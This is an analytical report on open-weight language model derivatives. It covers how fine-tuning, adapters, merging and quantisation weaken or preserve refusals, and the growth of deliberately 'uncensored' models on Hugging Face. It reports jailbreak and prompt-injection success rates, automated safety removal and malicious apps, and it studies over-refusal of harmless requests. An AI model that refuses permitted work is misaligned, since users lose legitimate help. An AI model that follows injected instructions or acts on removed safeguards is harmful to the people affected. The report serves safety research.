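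Some organisations start from base checkpoints because they want to do all of the chat tuning themselves. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1 base checkpoints and included safety examples in its own training data. These models lack Meta's safety tuning but still refuse some requests.

None of these reasons is related to avoiding refusals. But a developer who picks a base checkpoint to run a cleaner experiment becomes responsible for adding safety behaviour, and may have no interest in doing so.

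### DeepSeek's R1 distillations

DeepSeek has replaced other vendors' chat tuning on a large scale. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, along with six much smaller models trained to imitate it, a method called distillation. To make the smaller models, DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 training examples, most of them problems that R1 had worked through step by step, and fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on them. It used only supervised training, without the reinforcement learning it had used to train R1.

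DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from the base checkpoint Qwen2.5-32B, so it never had Alibaba's chat tuning, despite the "Qwen" in its name. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from a chat checkpoint, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so DeepSeek trained on top of Meta's tuning. Finding out how much of Meta's refusal behaviour survived would require testing.

People have downloaded the Qwen distillation 24.7 million times, compared with 22.2 million for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's own chat version of the same base. A second company's tuning has reached at least as many users as Alibaba's. But the Llama distillation has only 4.6 million downloads, compared with 11.9 million for its parent.

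The calculation above counts both distillations as chat checkpoints because they have had a form of chat tuning. When asking only whether the first vendor's safety work reaches the user, the Qwen distillation should be counted as a base checkpoint. This raises the base share from 9.3% to 10.4%, and counting both distillations as base checkpoints raises it to 10.6%.

Many users chose these DeepSeek models for their reasoning. They also got DeepSeek's judgement about what an assistant should refuse, to the extent that the models learned it from the 800,000 training examples.

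### Which families and sizes dominate

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's 69% may be a temporary high, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier level of 40% or more from May 2025 onwards. Qwen also had 46% of the downloads they had recorded by March 2026 (942 million of 2.04 billion), and Llama had 23%.

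Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models in its summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Google came second with 82,506, and Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year. The Qwen total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news story about the report's autumn edition.

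Those totals probably still include the bulk uploads. If all 63,000 direct derivatives of the two small Qwen1.5 models remain online, they make up about two-fifths of Qwen's 151,448. Without them, Qwen would have about 88,000, still roughly one and a half times Meta's total. Bulk uploads are less likely to have inflated Lambert and Brand's 69%, because it covers only derivatives that were new in February 2026 and had more than five downloads.

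Alibaba's own figures are much higher. In August 2026 it claimed more than 300,000 derivatives and over 3 billion downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026). Fortune compared the download claim with Hugging Face's figures for Google (418 million in 2026) and Meta (227 million). The comparison is unreliable because the Alibaba number comes from the company itself and may include downloads from other hubs, such as its own ModelScope.

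Independent counts also disagree. The website AI World, using the dataset that Longpre and colleagues published, put downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at more than 500 million in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand count only 476 million for all Llama models up to March 2026. Differences in filtering and in which copies count as Llama probably explain the gap. Shares within a single dataset are more reliable than comparisons of totals across datasets.

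Small models dominate every count. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and those with 7 to 9 billion account for a third. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as often as all models from Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined.

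Hugging Face's figures are even more lopsided. Models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the summer report. These figures cover every kind of model on the hub, so Lambert and Brand's narrower set is the better guide to chat models. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, is a small embedding model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search. It cannot hold a conversation or refuse a request.

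A model of 7 or 8 billion parameters runs on a good laptop, and a hobbyist can train an adapter for one on a single graphics card. The models people download most are therefore also the easiest to modify. They are less capable than the largest models, which limits the harm any one modified copy can do.

The largest models reach most of their users through hosting companies. DeepSeek accounts for 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, and its V3 and R1 models processed up to 75.6% of the tokens in OpenRouter's top-ten data in June 2025. The AI Wire reports that most American releases above 100 billion parameters are based on Chinese models. Hugging Face's count of derivatives excludes retuned models whose weights a company keeps private while selling access to them.

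People also go on using old models for years. More than half of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's lists are of models released before 2025. All-time totals favour older models, but recent downloads show the same pattern. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded in Hugging Face's summer report, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022. When a vendor improves the safety tuning in a new release, people still using the previous one don't benefit.

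### The people who repackage models

Many users download only copies that someone other than the vendor has quantised or converted to suit a particular program. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format, 54 of them published by Qwen. The number of repositories marked as GGUF grew by 464% over seven months in 2026, while the number marked for Transformers, the standard library for developers, grew by 16%.

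A few accounts do much of this work. AI World names Bartowski, an individual known for GGUF copies, and the MLX community, a group that converts models for Apple computers. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, publishes quantised copies and versions prepared for further training. Hugging Face ranked it the third-largest source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. If Hugging Face measured Unsloth and Meta the same way, between about 58,000 and 82,500 models have an Unsloth copy listed as their parent.

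The counts on vendors' own pages leave out fine-tunes of repackaged checkpoints, which affects any comparison of how often developers start from base and chat models. A developer who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has started from Alibaba's chat checkpoint, but the result is listed under Unsloth's page, not Qwen's. Unsloth also repackages base checkpoints, so the vendors' counts are too low for both kinds.

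The training that repackagers pass on depends on the checkpoint they start with. For example, Unsloth's GGUF version of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B descends from the base checkpoint Qwen3-8B-Base, which DeepSeek tuned on reasoning generated by a later version of R1. Someone who picks it from a menu in a desktop program gets a model that Alibaba pretrained, DeepSeek tuned for chat and Unsloth compressed.

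## What fine-tuning, merging and compression do to refusals

Most people who modify a chat checkpoint want it to do some task better or to fit on a smaller machine. Their changes can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Full fine-tuning sometimes removes most refusals, while adapters and moderate quantisation usually leave most in place. The effect of merging on refusals is the hardest to predict.

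### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning improves a model only on the examples in its training set. If a builder's dataset D consists of prompts x and answers y, the training program adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −(average over D of log p(y | x; θ)).

Suppose D is the set of 2,000 customer-support conversations from the earlier example. The assistant answers the customer in all of them, and none contains a harmful request followed by a refusal. A change to the weights that makes refusals less likely therefore doesn't increase the loss, so training doesn't correct it.

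Refusals are easier to remove than other abilities that aren't practised during fine-tuning, because most refusals come from a small change made to the weights late in training. Earlier research, summarised in *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026), describes this as "shallow" alignment, in which a refusal depends on the first few tokens of the answer. A model usually goes on to refuse if its answer starts with "I can't" and to help if it starts with "Here is".

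A made-up example shows how a small change in scores can weaken refusals. Suppose that after a harmful request, a chat checkpoint scores "I can't" 2 points above "Here is". Models convert scores to probabilities with exponentials, so if these were the only two openings, it would refuse with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If fine-tuning on helpful answers then raises the score of "Here is" by 3 points after every prompt, the probability of refusing falls to 1/(1 + e), or 27%, even though the score of "I can't" has not changed.

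In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern inside a Llama 3.1 model that they had fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples. The signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing, and training on 10 safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0%. Most of the vendor's safety training was evidently still in the weights, but it no longer determined the answer. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that take speech as input also still detected harmful requests after fine-tuning but refused them less.

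Fine-tuning damages refusals mostly through the training itself, though it helps somewhat to screen out the minority of examples that conflict with the safety tuning, which some researchers blame for the damage. When Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 examples that conflicted least, unsafe answers still rose to between 53% and 67%, depending on how they ranked the examples. With 100 random examples, the figure was 76%.

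### Full fine-tuning and adapters in controlled tests

Guo and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, before and after training on a general set of harmless instructions. They also tracked scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gets about 25%.

| Model and method | Unsafe answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 |
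|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

The full fine-tuning results overstate the practical risk. Few builders would publish a Llama model that scores 28% on MMLU, which is close to guessing. Qwen fine-tuned on 100 examples is more worrying, because it gave unsafe answers to almost two-thirds of harmful requests while its MMLU score fell by less than five points. A builder who checked only its general ability could easily miss the increase in unsafe answers.

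Adapters did much less damage, at least with little data. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested methods of this kind on a larger scale in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They trained four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations and evaluated 235 of the resulting versions. The average percentage of safe answers to 330 harmful requests fell by 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. Only Gemma had a significant decline.

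The fine-tuning method affected safety more than the length of training did. LoRA and a related adapter method tended to preserve safety or improve it slightly. Two methods that learn extra input vectors and leave the weights unchanged reduced it more often. Of about 50,000 adapter configurations that Taraghi and colleagues collected from Hugging Face, 96% were LoRA and about 2% used one of the two input-vector methods.

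Safety fell by more than these averages on some topics. It fell most for answers about child abuse and adult content, which were among the safest before training. Another 96 models, trained on harmless coding examples, became significantly less safe overall, though no more so than matched models trained on conversation.

It is unclear why LoRA did so little harm here when Guo and colleagues' Llama adapter reached 44.8%. Guo and colleagues used larger adapters, which can change the model more. The data used here may also have helped, since ChatGPT models generated one of the two conversation sets and may have included some refusals.

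Narrow tasks gave results in between. For *DataRx* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained adapters on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, code and translation. Averaged over three test sets, Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave unsafe answers to 14% to 31% of harmful requests, depending on the task, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 16% to 21%. Before training, the rates on one of those test sets were 12.75% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen. More aggressive training generally improved accuracy on the task and weakened refusals further, so a builder who tunes only for accuracy may well choose the less safe settings. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that adapters trained on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

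Absolute rates from different studies are hard to compare. On the same set of harmful requests, Guo and colleagues recorded 7% unsafe answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any fine-tuning, and Taraghi and colleagues recorded 16%, probably because the two groups used different AI models as judges. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that phrase matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes how a model words them. Older studies that count stock refusal phrases can therefore report a loss of safety that is partly a change in wording.

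### Derivatives that people download

Chen and colleagues, whose map of Hugging Face supplied many of the lineage figures above, also tested popular derivatives against their parents. They took the 100 fine-tuning pairs with the most combined downloads and dropped 25 in which either model lacked a chat template. Then they ran both models in each pair through three tests:

- Jailbreaks: 520 prompts that try to get harmful output.
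- Prompt injection: 4,900 cases in which the text a model is working on contains an instruction the user did not give. The attack succeeds if the model follows it.
- Hallucination: 10,000 news passages, with a check on whether the model's output stays faithful to each.

Each rate runs from 0 to 1, so a change of +0.10 is a rise of ten percentage points. The table gives the median change from parent to derivative, with the reported range in brackets. The ranges seem to leave out some outliers.

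| Type of fine-tuning | Pairs | Jailbreak success | Prompt-injection success | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | −0.03 (−0.15 to +0.36) | +0.22 (+0.16 to +0.36) | −0.06 (−0.21 to +0.07) |
| Adapters and similar | 16 | −0.04 (−0.09 to +0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to +0.03) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | −0.02 | +0.11 | 0.00 |

Full fine-tuning had no consistent effect on jailbreak rates. The median change across the 19 pairs was a decrease, so at least ten derivatives were harder to jailbreak than their parents, but at least one was much easier. Prompt injection succeeded more often against all the derivatives. Adapters had little effect on any of the test results, apart from a few outliers on prompt injection.

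The paper's summary goes beyond these figures. According to the summary, full fine-tuning "amplifies" risks and often raises jailbreak and prompt-injection risk by up to 50%. The data support a general rise only for prompt injection, and no reported change exceeds 0.36. Elsewhere in the paper, the same 50% describes the spread of the results, not their level.

Some of the pairs may also come from vendors' own chat tuning, since many vendors tag their chat checkpoint as a fine-tune of the base checkpoint. Chat tuning should make a model refuse more and follow instructions better, including injected ones, which is roughly the pattern in the first row. The medians are therefore a poor guide to how fine-tuning by somebody else changes a vendor's refusals. The samples are small, and nearly all the tests cover a single step from parent to derivative. Chen and colleagues checked six longer chains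 and found mostly the same patterns.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared public fine-tunes of two small models with the vendors' chat checkpoints. Seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 3.1 points lower on safety than the chat checkpoint, mostly because one of them lost 14.2 points. That fine-tune's scores were similar to those of Meta's base checkpoint, which scored 17.5 points below the chat checkpoint.

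Four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B were slightly safer than the original on average, but individual results ranged from 13.5 points worse to 18.5 points better. All four also refused harmless requests more often than the original. The one with the biggest safety gain did so most often, so it had probably become more likely to refuse almost anything. Han and Takahashi picked well-documented models and deliberately included some whose makers wanted weaker refusals, so these averages don't represent Hugging Face as a whole.

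### The 2024 toxicity study

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) studied six small models from Meta, Google and Microsoft. They gave each model 2,400 prompts, many chosen to draw out abuse, and scored the output with a hate-speech classifier. They then trained adapters for the chat checkpoints on Dolly, a harmless set of 15,000 instructions and answers.

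| Model | Toxic output, base | Chat | Chat after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Hawkins and colleagues suggested two explanations. If the models were forgetting their safety tuning, their rates should drift back towards those of the base checkpoints. If they were picking up patterns from Dolly, they should all end up at a similar rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B fit the first explanation well, but Gemma-2B overshot its base checkpoint by almost four points. The second also has some support, because the gap between the highest and lowest rates narrowed from 5.7 points to 3. Six models are too few to decide between the two explanations.

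The study also covered 12 community versions. A German version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced toxic text at almost the same rate as the original (4.0%), and a Chinese one at a slightly higher rate (5.5%). A version of Phi-3-mini reached 10%, nearly three times its parent's rate. The study is only indirect evidence about refusals, since a model can comply with a dangerous request politely. For example, a Gemma-2-2B derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals produced toxic text only 0.8% of the time.

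### Whether newer models hold up better

Nothing in this research shows that newer models keep their refusals better. Most of the controlled experiments use models from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The results remain relevant because people still download these models in large numbers, but they provide little evidence about 2026 releases. In the toxicity study, the newer Gemma and Phi models deteriorated slightly less than their predecessors, while the newer Llama deteriorated more.

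Differences between vendors are clearer. Mistral's 7B chat models gave many unsafe answers even before anyone modified them, so a builder who starts from one of them has less safety behaviour to lose. Taraghi and colleagues found that the safety of these models varied the most after further training.

Small reasoning models are a newer concern. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two such models with 1.5 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 54% to 58% of test prompts, compared with 6% to 22% for small Qwen2.5 and Llama chat models. The study also tested 12 variants of OLMo 3, an open model family, and the Instruct variants gave unsafe answers least often. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because some models may never have had much safety tuning.

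### Merges tend to resemble one parent

When two models are merged by averaging their weights, the result does not behave like an average of the two. Chen and colleagues tested eight merges, at least five of them from the Qwen2.5 family, and found that a merge's risk scores usually matched those of either its safest or its riskiest parent and were rarely close to the average. Two of the merges hallucinated about as little as their better parent, and a third about as much as its worse one. Eight merges are enough to show that a merge's risk shouldn't be assumed to be the average of its parents', but too few to show how often it matches the riskiest parent.

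Merging a chat checkpoint with its own base checkpoint is easier to study because researchers can vary the mix in steps. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested whether such merges made the confidence of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B more accurate. As the share of base weights grew, scores on a toxicity test fell, then levelled off near the base checkpoint's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, which makes sense because merging adds no new information.

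The paper argues that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base checkpoint, which anyone can already download, and so adds no new risk. This is reasonable when the concern is determined attackers, but not when it is users who download the merge expecting the chat checkpoint's refusals. The argument also does not apply to merges with a third party's fine-tune, which may be less safe than the base checkpoint.

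*When Skills Meet Safety* reports that most earlier safety tests of merges used fixed prompts and a narrow selection of models. Such tests may miss weaknesses that a persistent user would find by adapting the prompts. Some studies did find that merging improved safety.

### Moderate compression usually preserves refusals

Chen and colleagues also tested four chat models at 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly had jailbreak and prompt-injection rates similar to those of the originals. At 2 bits, both rates often dropped suddenly, especially in two small Sailor models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters, while hallucination generally increased. The most likely explanation is that the 2-bit copies were too damaged to carry out the attacker's instructions. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that low-bit quantisation tends to raise jailbreak rates,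 especially at 2 bits, which contradicts their results.

Moderate quantisation also had small effects in other tests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that the chat version of Gemma-7B gave safe answers 92.9% of the time at full precision and between 92.4% and 93.7% under four quantisation methods. Under a fifth method, 99.8% of the model's answers were invalid.

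The small effects that remain differ in direction. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer harmful requests than the original, while a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied with slightly more. The Llama copy also refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks more often than the original did.

It is therefore reasonable to count 4-bit and 8-bit copies of a chat checkpoint as still having the vendor's tuning when estimating bypass. Many people run models locally in this form, so counting these copies as bypass would inflate the estimate considerably.

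### Mixing in safety examples

Vendors can try to make their tuning resist later changes, but it is simpler for builders to add harmful requests paired with refusals to their own training data. Training then penalizes the model if it stops refusing those requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that if about 5% of the examples are refusals, a model often responds safely to around 95% of toxic prompts. For the company with 2,000 support conversations, that would mean about 100 extra examples and about 20 training steps on top of 375. Even poorly chosen examples can help. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 150 random safety examples cut a model's harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.48, and 150 clear refusals spread across types of harm cut it to 1.19.

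Some safety datasets can make a model less safe, however. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, drawn at random from one of two public collections. With the Aegis collection, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's unsafe answers fell from 20.2% to 7.5%, averaged over the seven tasks. With BeaverTails, they rose to 59.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 19.1% to 13.8% with Aegis and rose to 50.1% with BeaverTails. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increases to low-quality examples in BeaverTails. When they picked the examples that best addressed the model's existing weaknesses instead of sampling at random, Llama's rate was 4.3% with Aegis and 13.7% with BeaverTails.

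Accuracy on the builder's own task generally changed by no more than about two percentage points. The bigger problem is that the model starts refusing harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to ordinary phrases in the harmful training requests. The model learns to refuse other requests that contain them. The effect can be severe when refusals dominate the training data. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests cut unsafe answers from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless test prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

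Builders can reduce false refusals by adding harmless requests that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed these in equal numbers with harmful requests when training an 8-billion-parameter model. Refusals of plain harmless prompts fell from about a third to between 14% and 17%, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose by three to five percentage points, to between 5% and 8%. *Refuse without Refusal* found that safety examples which explain why a request is harmful, without stating a refusal, led to fewer false refusals than examples with a refusal statement, for sets of 256 to 2,048 examples.

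Adding the examples takes little effort, but a builder has to test the model on both harmful and harmless requests, before and after training, to tell whether they worked. None of the 12 community models in the 2024 toxicity study came with published safety results.

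## Models with safety tuning deliberately removed

Besides the builders who weaken a model's refusals by accident, some remove them on purpose. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do this at low cost, and more than a thousand accounts on Hugging Face have published models modified this way. These models make up roughly 2% of the derivatives on the hub, though the share depends heavily on what counts as one. Their makers mostly advertise them for unrestricted chat, erotica and fiction. A smaller number of people use them, or say they do, for hacking, fraud and extremism.

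### The 10a Labs count

The most recent large count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company collected 17,727 candidates from Hugging Face by searching for 55 terms that suggest missing safeguards, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and by taking everything from 15 accounts already known for such models. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates by type and rejected 30% as false matches. The rest, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of 3,471 original safety-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful training datasets.

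Nobody checked GPT-5's labels by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many models it missed or misclassified. The count also depends on how uploaders name and describe their models. The search would probably miss a safety-removed model with a neutral name and description, and the count could include a model whose uploader calls it uncensored even if its safety tuning is intact.

The labels seem broadly accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 models of this kind on 50 unsafe prompts. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified chat models. One of those five, a DeepSeek distillation, complied with 39%, so the other four averaged about 14%. The prompts varied widely in seriousness. Some asked for help with fraud or making drugs, but one asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules prohibit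 but few others do.

Developers published many more of these models once they could automate the removal of safety tuning. They released about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Automated removal accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole later period, developers still made about 155 a month in other ways, which is more than the earlier average, so automation probably explains most but not all of the increase.

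The people who make these models mostly start from popular ones. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new safety-removed uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed close to half since. Qwen and Llama each account for about 30% of the whole collection. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on consumer hardware, make up 41%.

### How copies spread

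There are about 2.4 compressed copies for every original, but the copies are unevenly spread. One producer's 192 originals have around 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. Without that producer, the overall ratio falls to 1.9. Some of the copies may come from originals older than January 2024, which would make the ratio slightly too high.

Producing and repackaging are mostly separate activities. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of producers also repackaged models. Most producers (61%) had published a single model. Repackaging is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. That account takes requests from users and runs a partly automated conversion service. Another of the three has published more than 26,000 models, but only 364 are copies of models with safety tuning removed, so some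 of the supply is a by-product of converting almost every model.

Because the copies are in other people's accounts, they stay online even if a hub or producer deletes the original. They also keep the changes that removed the original's safety tuning. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a sample of compressed copies in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and found that they answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

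It is less clear how often people download the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of safety-removed repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The download share is probably too low, because the busiest account in the data, which 10a Labs identifies as a repackager, received 21.5% of all downloads. Sokhansanj treated any repository without an explicit precision label as uncompressed, which may explain the discrepancy.

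### Applications follow ease of installation

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a safety-removed model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs 16% each. Most have little following. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, an average of about seven per application.

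The company classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, the other 1,232 as ambiguous and none as harmless. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. By contrast, in a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, two security specialists reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and judged most to be benign and 14 (6%) to be malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that the researchers labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"), which covers erotica but also, for example, a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The 25% figure therefore depends heavily on definitions and on an unvalidated classifier.

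The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before automation increased the supply of models. 10a Labs links the growth instead to the maturing of a registry from which a popular desktop program can install a model with one command. The description files of 43% of the applications mention that registry, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of models that the registry offers by default, and about 7% use models from the producer whose models repackagers copy most often.

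This is good evidence that developers choose models that are easy to install. It is weaker evidence that easier installation caused the growth, because a general boom in hobby AI projects during 2025 could have produced similar growth.

### Why the totals are not comparable

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 "uncensored" models as of July 2025. Hugging Face had about 1.8 million models in June 2025, which would make the uncensored share about 0.6%. Lin and colleagues compared their count with an older total of 700,000 models, from June 2024, which would make the share 1.7%.

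The researchers examined only 17,104 of the hub's models, most of which they found by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They trained a classifier to label these models using their descriptions and family links. For example, a model whose training data included a known toxic dataset was likely to be labelled "uncensored". The classifier was about 99% accurate on models the researchers had already labelled, but many of those carried an explicit "uncensored" tag, so they were probably easier than average to classify.

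| Study | Data up to | Models | Compressed copies | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | 75% | Any model judged to lack safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | about half | Text models matching keywords, including "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | 67% | Models whose makers intentionally removed safeguards, with copies and merges |

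The biggest difference is that Lin and colleagues' definition includes models that never had safeguards. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases by the French company Mistral or the research group EleutherAI, and some of these predate the routine use of refusal training. The researchers also had trouble separating base checkpoints from chat checkpoints. When the classifier labelled a Llama base checkpoint "uncensored", they recorded an error, reasoning that the model had been through safety training, although Meta had applied its chat tuning to the Instruct version.

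Subtracting one total from another therefore doesn't measure growth. The totals from Lin and colleagues and 10a Labs differ by fewer than 600 models, which would imply almost no growth between July 2025 and March 2026. Yet 10a Labs found between 879 and 1,077 new uploads a month in early 2026.

### A few models inflate the average download count

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The ten most downloaded models account for 85 million, or 47%, and the rest average about 8,100 each. Another 15 had more than a million each, so the top 25 account for at least 100 million, and the remaining models average fewer than 7,000.

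Even that figure is probably well above what a typical model gets. Only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so the median must be below 10,000 and could be far lower. The original Mistral and EleutherAI releases account for about 73 million of the downloads, so the average is a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

### Their share of all derivatives

The best-matched figures are from the summer of 2025. Hugging Face had 540,838 derivatives with a declared parent on 25 June, and Lin and colleagues' count from the following week is 2.1% of that number. Excluding the bulk uploads linked to two small Qwen models and one Gemma model raises the share to 2.6%. Allowing for undeclared derivatives, at the rate auditors found among popular text models, lowers it to about 1.5%. Sokhansanj's smaller count gives 1.6% before any adjustment.

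These percentages understate how common safety removal is among language models, because the derivatives include image generators and other non-language models. Qwen provides a rough check. 10a Labs' percentages imply about 3,800 safety-removed Qwen models by March 2026. The summer total and daily growth that Constellation Research quotes imply that Qwen had around 124,000 derivatives at that point. That would put the safety-removed share at about 3%, or 6% without the bulk uploads.

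Safety-removed models make up a much smaller share of all models on the hub. Hugging Face reported more than 2 million public models in its spring 2026 review, so 10a Labs' 12,182 would be at most 0.6%. But the share appears to be rising. The counter on Hugging Face's *Models* page had reached 3,192,960 by late October 2026, so the hub had gained roughly 86,000 models a month since June 2025. Around a thousand safety-removed uploads a month would be a little over 1% of those additions.

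More recent counts rely on labels that uploaders add to their models. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of one type with safety tuning removed, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July, based on several labels. Both figures are well below 10a Labs' total, probably because many uploaders don't add the labels.

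The number of models is a poor guide to how much people use them. The models in Sokhansanj's 2025 data had 43.1 million tracked downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single Qwen chat model. Individual models can still be very popular. In October 2026, one safety-removed version of a recent Qwen model on Hugging Face's trending list had 1.73 million downloads, compared with 7.52 million for Qwen's own release.

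### Why people say they want them

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members complained about "paternalistic" filters in commercial products, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut." Members wanted to set their own safety standards, and mentioned writing horror stories and erotic role-play. Some defended the role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

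The uses that makers advertise fit these accounts. Lin and colleagues searched model descriptions and tags for declared uses, and a model could have several. General uncensored content was the most common, at 44% of models, followed by NSFW role-play at 30%, sexual content at 21% and NSFW storytelling at 20%. Only 7% of models were advertised for unrestricted coding and under 4% for offensive cybersecurity. The figures for NSFW and sexual uses may be too high, since the researchers included "NSFW" and "lewd" among their search terms.

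Over-refusal also causes problems at work. Lin and colleagues found 1,390 models intended for coding, medicine or security, where legitimate questions often resemble harmful ones. For example, a security researcher may need working attack code to test a company's defences, and a doctor may need to ask about lethal doses. People interviewed by NPR said that models without safeguards could help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and that police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

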